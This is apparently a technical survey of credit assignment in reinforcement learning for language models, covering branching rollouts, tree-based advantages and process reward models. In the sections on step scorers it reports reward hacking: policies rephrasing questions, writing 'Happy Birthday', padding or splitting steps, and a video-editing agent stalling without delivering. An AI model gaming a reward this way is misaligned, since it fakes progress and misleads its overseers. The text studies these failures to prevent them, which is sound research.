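$$\frac{[V(s)-V(\text{root})]+[V(s)-V(\text{parent})]}{\sqrt{|L(s)|}}$$

A's parent is the root, so its credit is (0.25 + 0.25)/2 = +0.25. Flat GRPO treats the eight leaves as separate rollouts. Their rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each success gets +1 and each failure −1. The last column of the table shows a weaker effect, where A has 11 successes in 20 endings and B has 9.

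| Formula | Calculation for A | Credit for A | Credit with 11 and 9 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child minus parent | 0.75 − 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| Compared with the other sibling | 0.75 − 0.25 | +0.50 | +0.10 |
| Divided by the siblings' spread | (0.75 − 0.5)/0.25 | +1 | +1 |
| TreeRL | (0.25 + 0.25)/√4 | +0.25 | +0.02 |
| Flat GRPO, average over A's rollouts | (1 + 1 − 1 + 1)/4 | +0.50 | +0.10 |

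With two siblings, dividing by the spread gives +1 and −1 unless they tie, which discards the size of the effect. It also magnifies noise. If A and B both had a true value of 0.5, their average scores over four endings each would tie only 27% of the time, and in the other 73% the trainer would give full-sized credit to a chance difference. Guo and colleagues tried their method with and without the division on grade-school mathematics, using six siblings per fork, and it did slightly better without.

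TreeRL's comparison with the root can give a good step a negative weight. If a step after B raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.35, its value is 0.10 above its parent's but 0.15 below the root's, and the two differences add up to −0.05. Because the root's value acts as a baseline, this adds noise to the update but does not reverse it on average.

### What broadcasting already does on a tree

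Flat GRPO gives each rollout a single weight, but on a tree it still assigns different credit to different steps. A's text appears in four rollouts, with weights +1, +1, −1 and +1. Before weighting, each of its tokens has the same gradient in all four because the prefix is the same, so the text's total weight is +2. B's text has a total weight of −2, and the text before the fork has a total weight of zero.

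*TreeAdv* (Cao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) averages these weights explicitly, so each copy of A gets +0.5. The four copies still add up to +2, so the two methods differ only once clipping takes effect. Suppose several updates on the same batch have raised the probability of A's tokens above the upper limit. Under flat GRPO, the three positive copies stop contributing but the negative copy does not, so the update now pushes A down. With the averaged weights, all four copies are positive, so they all stop contributing.

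Tree-GRPO, introduced by Ji, Ma and colleagues in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also gives each rollout one number. It grows several trees per prompt, normalises each reward once within its own tree and once across all the trees, and adds the two results. Suppose the worked tree is joined by a second tree in which all eight rollouts fail. A success in the worked tree gets +1 within its tree and +1.73 across both, for a total of +2.73, while a failure gets −1 − 0.58 = −1.58. If the rollouts have equal lengths, the within-tree terms cancel on the text before the fork, and the across-tree terms sum to +4.62. That text therefore gets credit for starting the better tree, while the within-tree comparison separates A from B.

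Ji and colleagues prove that the within-tree part resembles direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. If every continuation of a prefix either wins or loses, the gradient has the form

$$p_{\text{win}}\,p_{\text{loss}}\left(\nabla\log p_{\text{win}}-\nabla\log p_{\text{loss}}\right)$$

Because the two probabilities sum to one, this expression equals $\nabla p_{\text{win}}$, the gradient of the chance of success. Any policy gradient with a reward of 0 or 1 can take this form, so it is not a special advantage of trees.

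He et al. also pass credit back from a fork to earlier steps, multiplying it by 0.95 for each step of distance. If a rollout gets +0.50 at a fork, a step ten places earlier gets about +0.30. This credit contains no information about the earlier step. All the siblings share that step, and their expected credit at the fork is zero whether the step was good or bad, so it receives zero credit on average. Measuring the step's effect requires branches that start before it.

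### Which text to train on

Kazemnejad and colleagues train only on the original rollout. Guo and colleagues do the same for short answers, but for long ones they use a tree version that trains on every segment with non-zero credit, because they consider discarding the branches too wasteful. Each fork has six branches and the tree has three levels, so one question produces 216 complete rollouts. To stop a single question from dominating an update, they spread these rollouts over eight rounds of training, with at most 32 from each question per round. In the later rounds, the model trains on text that an older policy generated.

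Within a segment, training uses only tokens that had a probability below 0.9, because near-certain tokens are unlikely to have changed the segment's value. Skipping these tokens has a large effect even without branches. On grade-school mathematics, models trained with the branching method for short answers were 9.3 percentage points more accurate than models trained with GRPO when both methods used all tokens, but only 3.1 points more accurate when both skipped the near-certain ones.

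If the update includes the branches, the trainer must also decide how to treat the text they share. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) masks it, setting its weight to zero. The model reviews its own rollout, identifies the turn where it went wrong, and writes advice on how to fix the problem. It then restarts from that turn with the advice in view. The training data joins the original prefix to the new ending but leaves out the advice, so that the model learns to make the correction unprompted. For both the original attempt and the retry, only the text from the restart onwards contributes to the update. Shi and colleagues argue that the shared prefix cannot show which attempt was better, so training on it would only add noise.

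Their argument is correct for a comparison between siblings. In the worked tree, the four endings after A have credits of +0.25, +0.25, −0.75 and +0.25 relative to their own average. These sum to zero, so they would give A's text no net update even without a mask. But A also did better than B, and a trainer that masks everything the four endings share discards that result. R3L compares each reward with all the rollouts for the prompt, which would show whether one opening led to better results than another. Because of the mask, however, the update reaches the opening turns of a failed rollout only if the model identifies one of them as the source of the failure. Samanta and colleagues avoid this gap in SRPO by also training on complete ordinary rollouts.

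The policy writes R3L's retries with the help of advice, and it would not give them the same probabilities without it. Their average reward is therefore not the value of the prefix under the policy, and the usual proof that the gradient is unbiased does not apply. Correcting for this would require the ratio of the probabilities with and without the advice, which Shi and colleagues consider too unreliable to use. They also multiply positive weights by three, so the update is closer to imitating successful corrections than to weighting each step by its advantage.

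### How branching changes the weight of a prefix

Even perfectly accurate credits can add up to the wrong gradient. Suppose a trainer samples four rollouts for a prompt, cuts one of them near the end and adds 12 branches there. Of the 16 endings, 13 now share one prefix. If each piece of text enters the loss once, that prefix accounts for 81% of the training on endings, up from 25% before branching. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* instead turns each branch into a full training sequence with its own copy of the prefix, so in this example the prefix would also count 13 times.

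Each credit still moves the policy in the right direction at its own prefix. But all prefixes share the model's parameters, so if a change helps at one prefix and hurts at another, the prefix with more branches has more influence on the result.

*OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by dividing weight at each fork. The original rollout has a weight of 1, and the branches at a fork split the weight of the text before the fork, so each of the 13 endings gets 1/13. The paper proves that the weighted sum has the same expected value as a sum over ordinary rollouts, provided the decision to branch and the weights depend only on the text before the fork.

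An experiment on a frozen model with 1.7 billion parameters compared gradients computed with and without branch weights, using the same unbiased credits for both. The reference was a gradient from 32 groups of independent rollouts. As the number of extra endings rose from 0 to 15, the relative bias without branch weights rose from 0.13 to 0.49. With branch weights it stayed between 0.12 and 0.13, the same level as with no branching. This remaining bias presumably reflects the limited number of samples.

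With the right weights, the extra endings improved the gradient estimate only slightly. With four trees, 15 extra endings reduced the mean squared error of the gradient from 0.0285 to 0.0239, a drop of 16%. Without the weights, the error rose to 0.2398.

In a balanced tree, training on full copies of every rollout keeps the right proportions, because each opening appears once for every ending that follows it. Counting each segment only once gives the endings too much weight. A tree with six branches at each of three levels has six opening segments and 216 final ones, so the final text gets 36 times as much weight relative to the openings as it would in ordinary rollouts. Using full copies and dividing each segment's weight by the square root of the number of leaves below it, as TreeRL does, would reduce this factor to six. Hou and colleagues adopted the square root to avoid overfitting to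 repeated text and because it improved their results, but they do not derive it from the policy gradient.

### Finding a tree in ordinary rollouts

A group of ordinary rollouts already forms a tree if some of them begin with the same text. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, use this to estimate values without sampling any branches. Their method, TEMPO, sets the value of a prefix to the average reward of all rollouts in the group that share it. It then adds the change in value at each token to GRPO's usual weight:

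$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{[r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)]+[V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)]}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the eight rollouts in the worked tree were independent and four of them started with A. In each of those four, the token that separates A from B would get an extra 0.25/0.5 = +0.5. Where no rollouts diverge, the value does not change, and the formula reduces to GRPO.

After a rollout has diverged from all the others, the only estimate of its value is its own final reward. The token where it becomes unique therefore gets the entire remaining change in value. In A's failed rollout, the value drops from 0.75 to 0 at that token, which adds −0.75/0.5 = −1.5 to the token's weight, even if the model made its mistake a thousand tokens later. Repeated sampling would average out this error in credit, but a single group doesn't show where in the unique part the mistake occurred.

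Exact overlaps also quickly become rare. If two rollouts choose the same next token 95% of the time, only 8% of pairs are still identical after 50 tokens, and fewer than one in 25,000 after 200. TEMPO can therefore distinguish between different openings, but deep inside a long solution it usually has no rollouts with a shared prefix to compare.

*LEAF* (Gerogiannis, Yegorova and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to models that answer questions about speech or translate it, where many responses share their first words. It samples eight responses for each prompt and chooses up to two positions where the policy wrote an improbable token. It then groups the responses that are identical up to each position, drops any prefix that occurs only once, and assigns credit with TreeRL's formula. It chooses positions by improbability because overlap can only fall as the text gets longer, so looking for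 the most overlap would pick stock phrases at the start. Each position can produce at most four groups of two or more responses, so many values are estimated from only two rewards. If no prefix repeats, LEAF pushes each response in the same direction as GRPO.

Agents rarely produce identical transcripts, but different transcripts can reflect the same progress. *RTMC* (Wang, Zheng and Xu, 2026) therefore matches states by a short summary of what the agent has done, called a signature. For software repair, the signature records which part of a file the agent viewed, to the nearest 100 lines, a code identifying the content of each edit, and whether tests passed. Opening a file in an editor and printing it from the command line count as the same action. The credit for an action is the average return after taking it in a given state minus the average return from all rollouts that reached that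 state.

If only one rollout reached a state, these two averages are equal and the credit is zero. Because this happens often, Wang and colleagues blend the state's average with the success rate of the whole group, as if two more rollouts had passed through the state with the group's average result. If the group succeeds half the time, a state that only one successful rollout visited gets a value of (1 + 2 × 0.5)/3 = 0.67, and the action there gets about +0.33. If the rollout failed instead, the action gets about −0.33. These credits are the broadcast weights reduced by a third, so where rollouts do not overlap, the method still gives every step in a rollout the same credit.

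Looser matching finds more overlaps but can bring back confounding. Two agents may have opened the same files, but only one has worked out in its reasoning what caused the bug. The signature records that an agent stopped to think but not what it concluded. If the agent that understood the bug also tends to choose a particular next action, that action gets credit for the earlier insight.

### When selection distorts the credit

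A trainer often decides where to branch, or which branches to keep, after seeing part of the results. Suppose it tries four candidate steps, runs each to the end once and keeps the best. If every candidate has a true value of 0.5, at least one run succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, so the kept step scores about 0.94 on average. New branches from that step would still succeed only half the time. The score is too high because the same outcome is used both to choose the step and to score it. Scoring the chosen step with fresh branches removes this error.

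Selection can distort values even if it doesn't use the reward. *SIPO* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies search agents trained by finding improbable segments, returning to the point before each one and sampling new continuations. The original segments scored 0.076 lower on average than the new ones (95% interval 0.056 to 0.096), while two new continuations from the same point differed by only 0.001. Improbable text tended to lead to worse results, so the selected segments were more likely to be ones that led to failure.

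Their correction estimates how much of an original segment's score is due to its selection:

$$\tilde V=V-w\,\hat a\,h(r,n)$$

Here $h(r,n)$ is the expected score of the $r$-th highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The slope $\hat a$, estimated from all candidates in the previous batch, measures how the outcome changes with improbability, and $w$ sets the strength of the correction. The most improbable of 20 segments has $h\approx1.87$, so if the slope is −0.05 and $w=1$, the correction raises its value by about 0.09. When Fu and colleagues tested this model on 1,536 pairs of original and new segments, it predicted an average gap of −0.105, compared with an actual gap of −0.078. The predicted direction was right, but the correction at full strength would be about a third too large.

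Raising the original's value helps estimate the value of the prefix, but it can distort the credit of the original segment. Suppose an agent writes its usual query 80% of the time and succeeds in 60% of those runs. Otherwise it writes an unusual query and succeeds in 20% of those runs. The value of the prefix is 0.52. If the trainer adds one new branch whenever the unusual query appears, the two branches average (0.2 + 0.52)/2 = 0.36, which is too low. Raising the original's value to 0.52 fixes the average. But 0.2 was the correct value for the unusual query, because the trainer selected that query for its wording and not for its outcome. After the correction, the update no longer discourages the unusual query, even though it is worse.

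SIPO uses the corrected values for both the earlier steps and the original segment. In one experiment with a single training run per configuration, adding the correction to the method's two other changes raised average accuracy by 1.8 points, but the correction alone added only 0.4. SIPO also samples two new continuations at each selected point, rather than one at twice as many points, so that the new continuations can be compared fairly with each other.

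Lu and colleagues accept some selection bias to find rare successes. Their search uses a value network to find the point where a rollout fell furthest short of its predicted reward, then samples new endings from there. This violates the condition their branch weights rely on, because the decision to branch depends on what came after the fork. In deterministic environments, they also credit earlier steps with the best ending found instead of the average. If later outcomes count in full, A and B in the worked tree both get 1 − 0.5 = +0.50, since each has at least one successful ending. This is meant to train the policy to return to places where success is possible, even before it can succeed from them reliably, but a step that usually leads to failure can get as much credit as one that usually leads to success.

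They bound the total error in the expected gradient $\bar g$ as follows:

$$\lVert\bar g-\nabla J\rVert\le\varepsilon_0+\min\{2pC,\;2\rho C+\varepsilon_{\text{backup}}\}$$

Here $p$ is the share of trees that receive extra branches, and $C$ is an upper limit on the gradient's size for one tree or rollout. The term $\varepsilon_0$ is any bias present before branching, such as errors in the value network, and $\varepsilon_{\text{backup}}$ is the bias from using the best ending instead of the average. The term $\rho$ limits how much weight moves from the original rollouts to the new branches. Each extra branch can halve the weight of the original path, so with at most $S$ expansions per tree, $\rho$ is no more than $p(1-2^{-S})$.

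If a quarter of the trees get one expansion each, the bias from the search is at most $0.5C$, or $0.25C+\varepsilon_{\text{backup}}$ if that is smaller. Gradients from different rollouts largely cancel, so $C$ can be many times the size of the average gradient. The bias from the search therefore disappears as the trainer expands fewer trees, but the bound on it can still be larger than the average gradient.

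## Training a model to predict what branches would show

A trainer can sample branches once from many prefixes, label each step with the outcomes of its branches, and train a process reward model to predict those labels from the text. The reward model then scores a step in one pass, so the trainer doesn't need to sample new branches for every update. But the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, and how quickly it does so depends heavily on how the trainer combines the scores of successive steps.

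### From branch outcomes to step labels

Lightman and colleagues relied on people to judge each step, which is slow and expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) used branches instead. A model called the completer continues a solution eight times from the end of each step. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

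*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) needed far fewer branches because it searched only for the first error. Its algorithm, OmegaPRM, starts in the middle of a failed solution. If any continuation from there succeeds, the search moves to the second half, and otherwise to the first half, until only one step remains. A ten-step solution takes at most four tests. The algorithm also keeps the continuations and searches the failed ones in turn, favouring those that went wrong from a promising prefix. Luo and colleagues trained a scorer on 1.5 million labels collected this way and used it to weight votes among many sampled answers. This raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro on 500 competition problems from 51% to 69.4%, though the gain came from choosing among answers, not from reinforcement learning.

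These labels measure whether the completer can still succeed, not whether the step is correct. In the counting problem, the policy recovers from the faulty ninth step 10% of the time. With eight continuations, at least one succeeds 57% of the time, so the hard label marks the error as correct more often than not, and a binary search would then place the error at the tenth step. On hard problems, the hard label can instead mark a correct step as wrong. If the completer solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight continuations from a sound opening step fail 66% of the time. Soft labels are right on average, but each one is as noisy as any other estimate from eight branches.

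A scorer can smooth out some of this noise because it learns from many similar steps. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) found that covering more solutions with fewer continuations per prefix gave a better scorer when the sampling budget was small, but more continuations per prefix helped more when it was large.

### Labels from an older policy

Labels go out of date as training changes the policy. If the policy learned to recover from the addition error half the time, the advantage of adding the 33 would shrink from −0.6 to −0.3, but a scorer trained on the old labels would still give −0.6. The new policy also writes text that the completer rarely produced, so the scorer has little basis for its predictions there.

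Retraining the scorer helps with both problems but normally requires new branches. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, avoid this cost by learning from the ordinary rollouts. In their method, iStar, the trainer pairs better rollouts with worse ones at every update and trains a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, to favour the better ones. A step's score is

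$$r_\phi(s,a)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the step and $\beta$ is a constant. The score is positive if the second model finds the step more likely than the policy did.

On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a 7-billion-parameter agent completed 86.5% of tasks when the trainer added these scores to RLOO's credit, compared with 77.4% for RLOO alone. On a box-pushing puzzle, the figures were 91.7% and 86.3%. The method also works where no program can check the outcome. In difficult social conversations with GPT-4o as both partner and judge, another model's score rose from 6.68 to 7.16 out of 10. The paper calls this a 48% increase, but it is 0.48 points. Because iStar never branches, its step scores come from generalising across whole rollouts and lack the direct comparison that a shared prefix allows.

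### Levels, changes and the minimum

Even accurate predictions can make a bad reward. Suppose the predicted chance of success after five successive steps is 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. The third and fourth steps are idle, for instance because they restate the problem. A trainer could add up the predicted levels, add up the changes from one step to the next, or take the lowest level. The table shows the total for the same solution with different numbers of idle steps:

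| | No idle steps | Two idle steps | Twelve idle steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of levels | 1.5 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| Sum of changes | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the reward is the sum of the scorer's predictions, each idle step at a prediction of 0.4 adds 0.4. Solving the problem directly, with predictions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, gives a total of 1.5, but a rollout that reaches 0.4, idles for three more steps and never answers gets 1.8. If the reward is instead the change in prediction at each step, the intermediate predictions cancel, and solving the problem gives 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 regardless of the number of idle steps. The policy can still gain by ending on text that the scorer overrates, unless the verifier supplies the last value.

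Taking the minimum doesn't reward idling either. It suits scores for whether each step is correct, since one wrong step can ruin a solution. Predictions of success are a worse fit, because a low prediction at the start may only mean that the problem is hard. Here the minimum comes from the first step, so the jump from 0.4 to 0.9 doesn't raise the score.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that changes are safe in a sense that levels are not. Let $\mu$ be any reference policy, and reward each step by its advantage under $\mu$. The total expected reward of a policy $\pi$ is then

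$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi)=J(\pi)-J(\mu)$$

where $J$ is the average true reward. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the policy that maximises the summed advantages also maximises the true reward. This holds even if $\mu$ is a poor policy.

Their counterexample for levels has two choices. The first leads left or right. On the left, the second choice pays 1 or 0, and on the right it pays 2/3 or 1/2. The best plan is to go left and take the 1. The reference policy goes left but always makes the worse second choice, so it ends up with 0. From its point of view, going left has an action value of 0 and going right has an action value of 1/2. The table gives the totals for each route when the better second choice follows:

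| First move | True reward | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A policy that maximises the summed action values goes right and loses a third of the available reward, while one that maximises the summed advantages goes left. The two rewards lead to different choices only when they are summed across steps. A policy that took the highest-scoring step each time would go right under both, because the action values and advantages at a given prefix differ by a constant.

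With a learned scorer, the guarantee weakens as the scorer's errors grow, and weakens further if the new policy often takes steps that were rare in the scorer's training data. Covering those steps is hard for text because each prefix contains all the steps before it. The data would essentially have to cover whole rollouts, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge in a related part of their analysis.

### Whose progress to measure

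Setlur and colleagues reward changes too, but they measure them under a separate policy, the prover. Each step has the weight

$$Q^\pi(s,a)+\alpha A^\mu(s,a)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\mu$ is the prover and $\alpha$ sets how much progress counts. If the prover were the policy itself, the added term would only rescale the expected update, since the policy gradient already weights steps by their advantage. Branching from the policy itself can still reduce noise.

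A prover is useful only if its success rate differs between the policy's steps. The advantages are close to zero if the prover is so weak that it fails after every step, or so strong that it succeeds after every step. One possible prover samples $K$ complete answers and keeps the best, so from a prefix with value $Q$ it succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q)^K$. Suppose the policy succeeds 5% of the time after one step and 20% after another, a gap of 15 percentage points. With $K=4$, the prover succeeds 19% and 59% of the time, and the gap widens to 40 points. With $K=32$, it succeeds 81% and almost 100% of the time, and the gap shrinks to 19 points. In one set of search experiments, a prover with $K=4$ worked better than one with $K=2$ or $K=32$.

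The steps that help the prover must also be roughly the ones that help the policy. A stronger model may finish a solution by a method that the policy cannot carry out, and rewarding steps that help that model would then push the policy towards starting solutions it cannot finish. Both requirements appear in Setlur and colleagues' theorem, where the guaranteed improvement grows with the variance of the prover's advantages across the policy's steps and falls if those advantages conflict with the policy's own.

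They trained scorers to predict the prover's advantages and used them to train models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on mathematics. Accuracy rose by 11 and 15 percentage points respectively, in both cases over 7 points more than with outcome rewards alone. Training also reached a given accuracy in about one-sixth as many iterations, though this count excludes the sampling needed to build the scorer. When they instead rewarded the levels predicted under strong provers, the policy learned to rephrase the question without ever solving it. Under a strong prover, almost any harmless step has a high level, so rephrasing earns a high reward.

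The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, although each policy overtook it within a few updates. This suggests that the scorer's ageing matters less when the reward measures progress under a fixed prover, because the prover's values do not change as the policy learns. The scorer can still make errors on unfamiliar text.

Rewarding progress in failed rollouts also seems to preserve more ways of solving a problem. With 64 or more attempts per problem, the smaller model solved fewer problems after training on outcome rewards alone than after supervised training. Adding progress rewards prevented this drop.

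### Training on the sum and on the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the sum and the minimum directly. Their scorer learned from Lightman and colleagues' human labels, so the experiments test the form of the reward and not the quality of branch labels. In their minimum form, every step up to the worst one receives the worst step's score, and later steps receive nothing. To implement this, they multiply each score $r_i$ by a weight that is largest for the lowest scores, and then add up the results as usual:

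$$r_i^*=\frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_j\exp(-r_j/T)}\,r_i$$

As $T$ approaches zero, only the lowest score keeps any weight. They used $T=0.1$.

Training with the ordinary sum collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Training with the minimum form stayed stable for over 200 steps and reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on verified answers alone. On one benchmark, it also matched the accuracy of training on verified answers in about 30% as many steps.

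The researchers then gave the trainer correct answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems and added the verifier's reward on those, which raised the average to 53.3%. Most of this gain came from one small competition benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Across the other four, the average was 46.0%, compared with 45.4% for the scorer alone and 45.3% for verified answers alone. The combination also had the best average with two other models, by 2 to 3 points. The stronger reason to add verified answers is that they kept training stable. With the scorer alone, even the minimum form failed at around step 270, when the predicted rewards kept rising as the true success rate fell sharply. This happened in every scorer-only run.

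Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which the policy exploited the scorer:

- With the summed form, it wrote general thoughts about a problem and no solution, because such steps scored higher than attempts to calculate.
- With a baseline that subtracted an average score for every step, it put the whole answer into one enormous step, because each additional step cost it reward.
- In scorer-only training, it wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The scorer rates a step from the text so far, so it gave these harmless openings high scores although no solution followed.

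The second hack came from the baseline and disappeared when the researchers replaced that baseline. The third is harder to remove by changing how the scores are combined, because even the lowest score in an empty answer can be high. A final check of the answer catches this hack immediately.

### Tying step scores to the final result

Agents exploit step rewards in a similar way. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent with a judge that rewarded useful turns, such as inspecting the footage. After about 30 updates, the judge's rewards kept rising while the quality of the finished edits fell. The agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before delivering anything. In the end, 44.1% of its rollouts ran out of turns, compared with 0.3% for GRPO with outcome rewards only.

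Gradually reducing the weight on the judge's scores fixed most of this. The agent could learn good habits early and then train on the outcome alone. On three types of task, it scored 0.568, about the same as the 0.559 for outcome-only training. On a fourth, it improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 for outcome-only training.

Another remedy is to reward steps only if the rollout succeeds. *VeriGate* uses the verifier to gate step-level supervision, so the reliable final check limits the scorer's influence. But *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns against a strict gate at the start. An agent rewarded for each completed field in a web form can keep filling in fields and never submit the form. But if only a successful submission earns reward, an agent that always fails gets no signal. The guide recommends always keeping rewards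 for structure and safety, checking progress from the actual state of the website, and gating extras such as efficiency only once the agent sometimes succeeds.

iStar adds its step scores to the outcome credit without a gate. Its researchers found that normalising the two separately before adding them worked better than merging the raw rewards, with 89.1% success on WebShop compared with 81.3% in single runs. They take this as evidence for gating credit by final success. But because the formula is a sum, a high enough step score can still reinforce a step in a failed rollout.

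*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the scorer only to find the first error in a wrong answer. Its method, VPPO, gives a correct answer a reward of 1, whatever its step scores. In a wrong answer, the first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first error. The text before that step gets a reward of 0.5, and everything from that step onwards gets 0. How far a score is above or below 0.8 makes no difference, so the policy gains nothing by raising a score that is already above it.

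Suppose two of a group's eight rollouts are correct and the other six fail like the counting solution, each with 80% of its text before the error. Each failed rollout has an average reward of 0.4 per token, so the group's mean is 0.55. Subtracting that mean gives correct answers +0.45, the good openings of failed rollouts −0.05, and the text from the error onwards −0.55. Broadcast credit would give all the text in a failed rollout −0.25. For a stronger, instruction-tuned model, the researchers also raise any negative weight on a good opening to zero.

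VPPO scored higher on average than GRPO across eight mathematics benchmarks with all three models tested: 35.4% against 33.7%, 38.0% against 36.6%, and 44.8% against 42.9%. A method that mixed the average step score into the final reward scored lower than GRPO with each model, at 31.8%, 35.2% and 39.8%. VPPO and this method used the same scorer, so whether the scores help or hurt can depend on how they are used in training.

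VPPO also learns from groups in which every rollout fails, since their openings can still earn reward. The evidence that these openings are useful comes from a test on 30 competition problems. On eight of them, the model failed all 32 attempts but produced at least one correct answer when it continued from the good part of a failed solution. But the test used 32 continuations from each failed solution, up to 1,024 per problem, so some of these successes may just reflect the extra attempts.

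Even with this limited use of the scorer, the policy learned to exploit it by splitting a long faulty step into many short ones, so that more of its text came before the first error. The researchers then withheld the reward from the last part of the good opening, over a length equal to that of the problem statement. The number of steps fell substantially and accuracy improved.

### Predictions and live branches

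Scoring steps takes much less compute than branching. VPPO's scorer increased the time per training step by about 10%. A scorer can also give credit when every branch would fail, or when the trainer cannot restore the environment. Its errors are harder to deal with than the noise in branch credit, because rerunning the scorer repeats the same mistake. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that a process reward model estimated the chance of success poorly, and that its scores became less reliable further from the final answer. The final reward also gives the least guidance for those earlier steps.

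The policy can also exploit a scorer by writing text that the scorer overrates. PPO's value network makes errors too, but PPO uses its predictions to measure how much better than expected the real reward was, and does not reward the policy for high predictions. Live branches are even safer, because the policy can inflate their credit only through the verifier, for instance by finding wrong answers that it accepts. A step that restates the question has an expected credit of zero, since branches before and after it succeed equally often. If the policy writes "Happy Birthday" and stops, the verifier finds no answer and returns 0.

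PCCC-RL checks a random sample of predictions with replays, so that on average the policy gains nothing by fooling the scorer. Suppose a worthless step gets a predicted credit of 0.9, and the trainer replays one step in five. Four times out of five, the step gets +0.9. When the step is replayed, the replay shows no benefit, and the correction changes its credit to 0.9 − 5 × 0.9 = −3.6. The step's average credit is therefore zero.

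## Deciding whether branching is worth its compute

Suppose a rollout has 4,000 tokens in ten equal steps, and the trainer samples nine branches from the start of every step. If each branch is as long as the text it replaces, a branch from the first step takes 4,000 tokens, one from the second takes 3,600, and one from the last takes 400. One branch from each step adds up to 22,000 tokens, so nine from each take 198,000, about 50 times the length of the original rollout. Four branches from the midpoint take 4 × 2,000 = 8,000 tokens.

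Generating $K$ branches from the start of each of $n$ equal steps generally takes $K(n+1)/2$ times as many tokens as the original rollout. If steps stay the same length, the number of extra tokens grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. With $K = 9$ and 400-token steps, a 23,000-token answer would need about 6 million extra tokens, enough for more than 260 complete answers of that length.

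Instead of branching, the trainer could use the same tokens for ordinary rollouts. Under idealised conditions, both methods update the policy in the same direction on average, so branching is worthwhile only if it makes the policy learn faster for the same compute.

### Reusing the shared text

Each branch starts from the model's internal calculations for the prefix. In the ten-step example, recomputing them for every branch would mean processing 162,000 tokens of existing text. Keeping the key-value cache from the original rollout avoids nearly all of this work. The saving is smaller than the token count suggests, because a model processes existing text many tokens at a time but generates new text one token at a time. The branches must still generate all 198,000 new tokens, even with the cache.

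Training on the branches also takes extra compute. With four branches from the midpoint, the original and the branches form five sequences of 4,000 tokens. That is 20,000 tokens in total, but only 12,000 are distinct because all five sequences share the first 2,000. Ordinary training software processes all 20,000, while tree attention processes the shared text once and lets each token attend only to the text on its own path.

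The usual way to process shared text only once is to pack the whole tree into one calculation, so memory use grows with the size of the tree. A large tree may not fit, and splitting it up means processing some of the shared text again. *AREAL-DTA* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead follows one path at a time from the root to an ending, and frees the memory for each stretch of text once no remaining path includes it. Peak memory then depends on the length of the longest rollout rather than the size of the whole tree.

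On a multi-turn agent benchmark where the rollouts contained 9.43 times as many tokens as the tree, the system trained up to 8.31 times faster on one worker than when the software treated each rollout separately. The complete pipeline ran only 2.28 times faster, because it still had to generate every rollout. VinePPO would gain nothing from this technique, since it leaves the branches out of the update.

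### VinePPO against PPO

In VinePPO (posted in 2024, published in 2025), Kazemnejad and colleagues trained RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion) on grade-school math problems from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. Every method trained on 64 rollouts per question. VinePPO was more accurate than PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both datasets, but the comparison was not at equal compute, because VinePPO generated its branches in addition to the 64 rollouts.

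On MATH, VinePPO's training steps took longer than PPO's, but it matched PPO's best accuracy sooner because it needed fewer steps. With the smaller model, an average step took 380 seconds with VinePPO and 80 with PPO, but VinePPO needed 9 times fewer steps and reached that accuracy 3.0 times faster. With the larger model, an average step took 583 seconds with VinePPO and 312 with PPO, but VinePPO needed 2.8 times fewer steps and was 1.51 times faster.

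The larger model's figures are consistent, since taking 2.8 times fewer steps, each 1.87 times as long, gives a 1.5-fold saving in time. For the smaller model, the average step times imply only a 1.9-fold saving, so the steps before VinePPO caught up with PPO must have been faster than average if the 3.0-fold figure is correct. In either case, VinePPO matched PPO in less time on both models, using settings that the researchers had tuned for PPO.

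The slowdown was much smaller than the number of generated tokens suggests, because answers had at most 1,024 tokens and modern software generates many branches in parallel. VinePPO also avoids training a value network, which for the larger model needs 112 gigabytes of memory with its optimiser. With the larger model on GSM8K, where answers are short, VinePPO's steps were faster than PPO's. These factors would help less with answers of 20,000 tokens.

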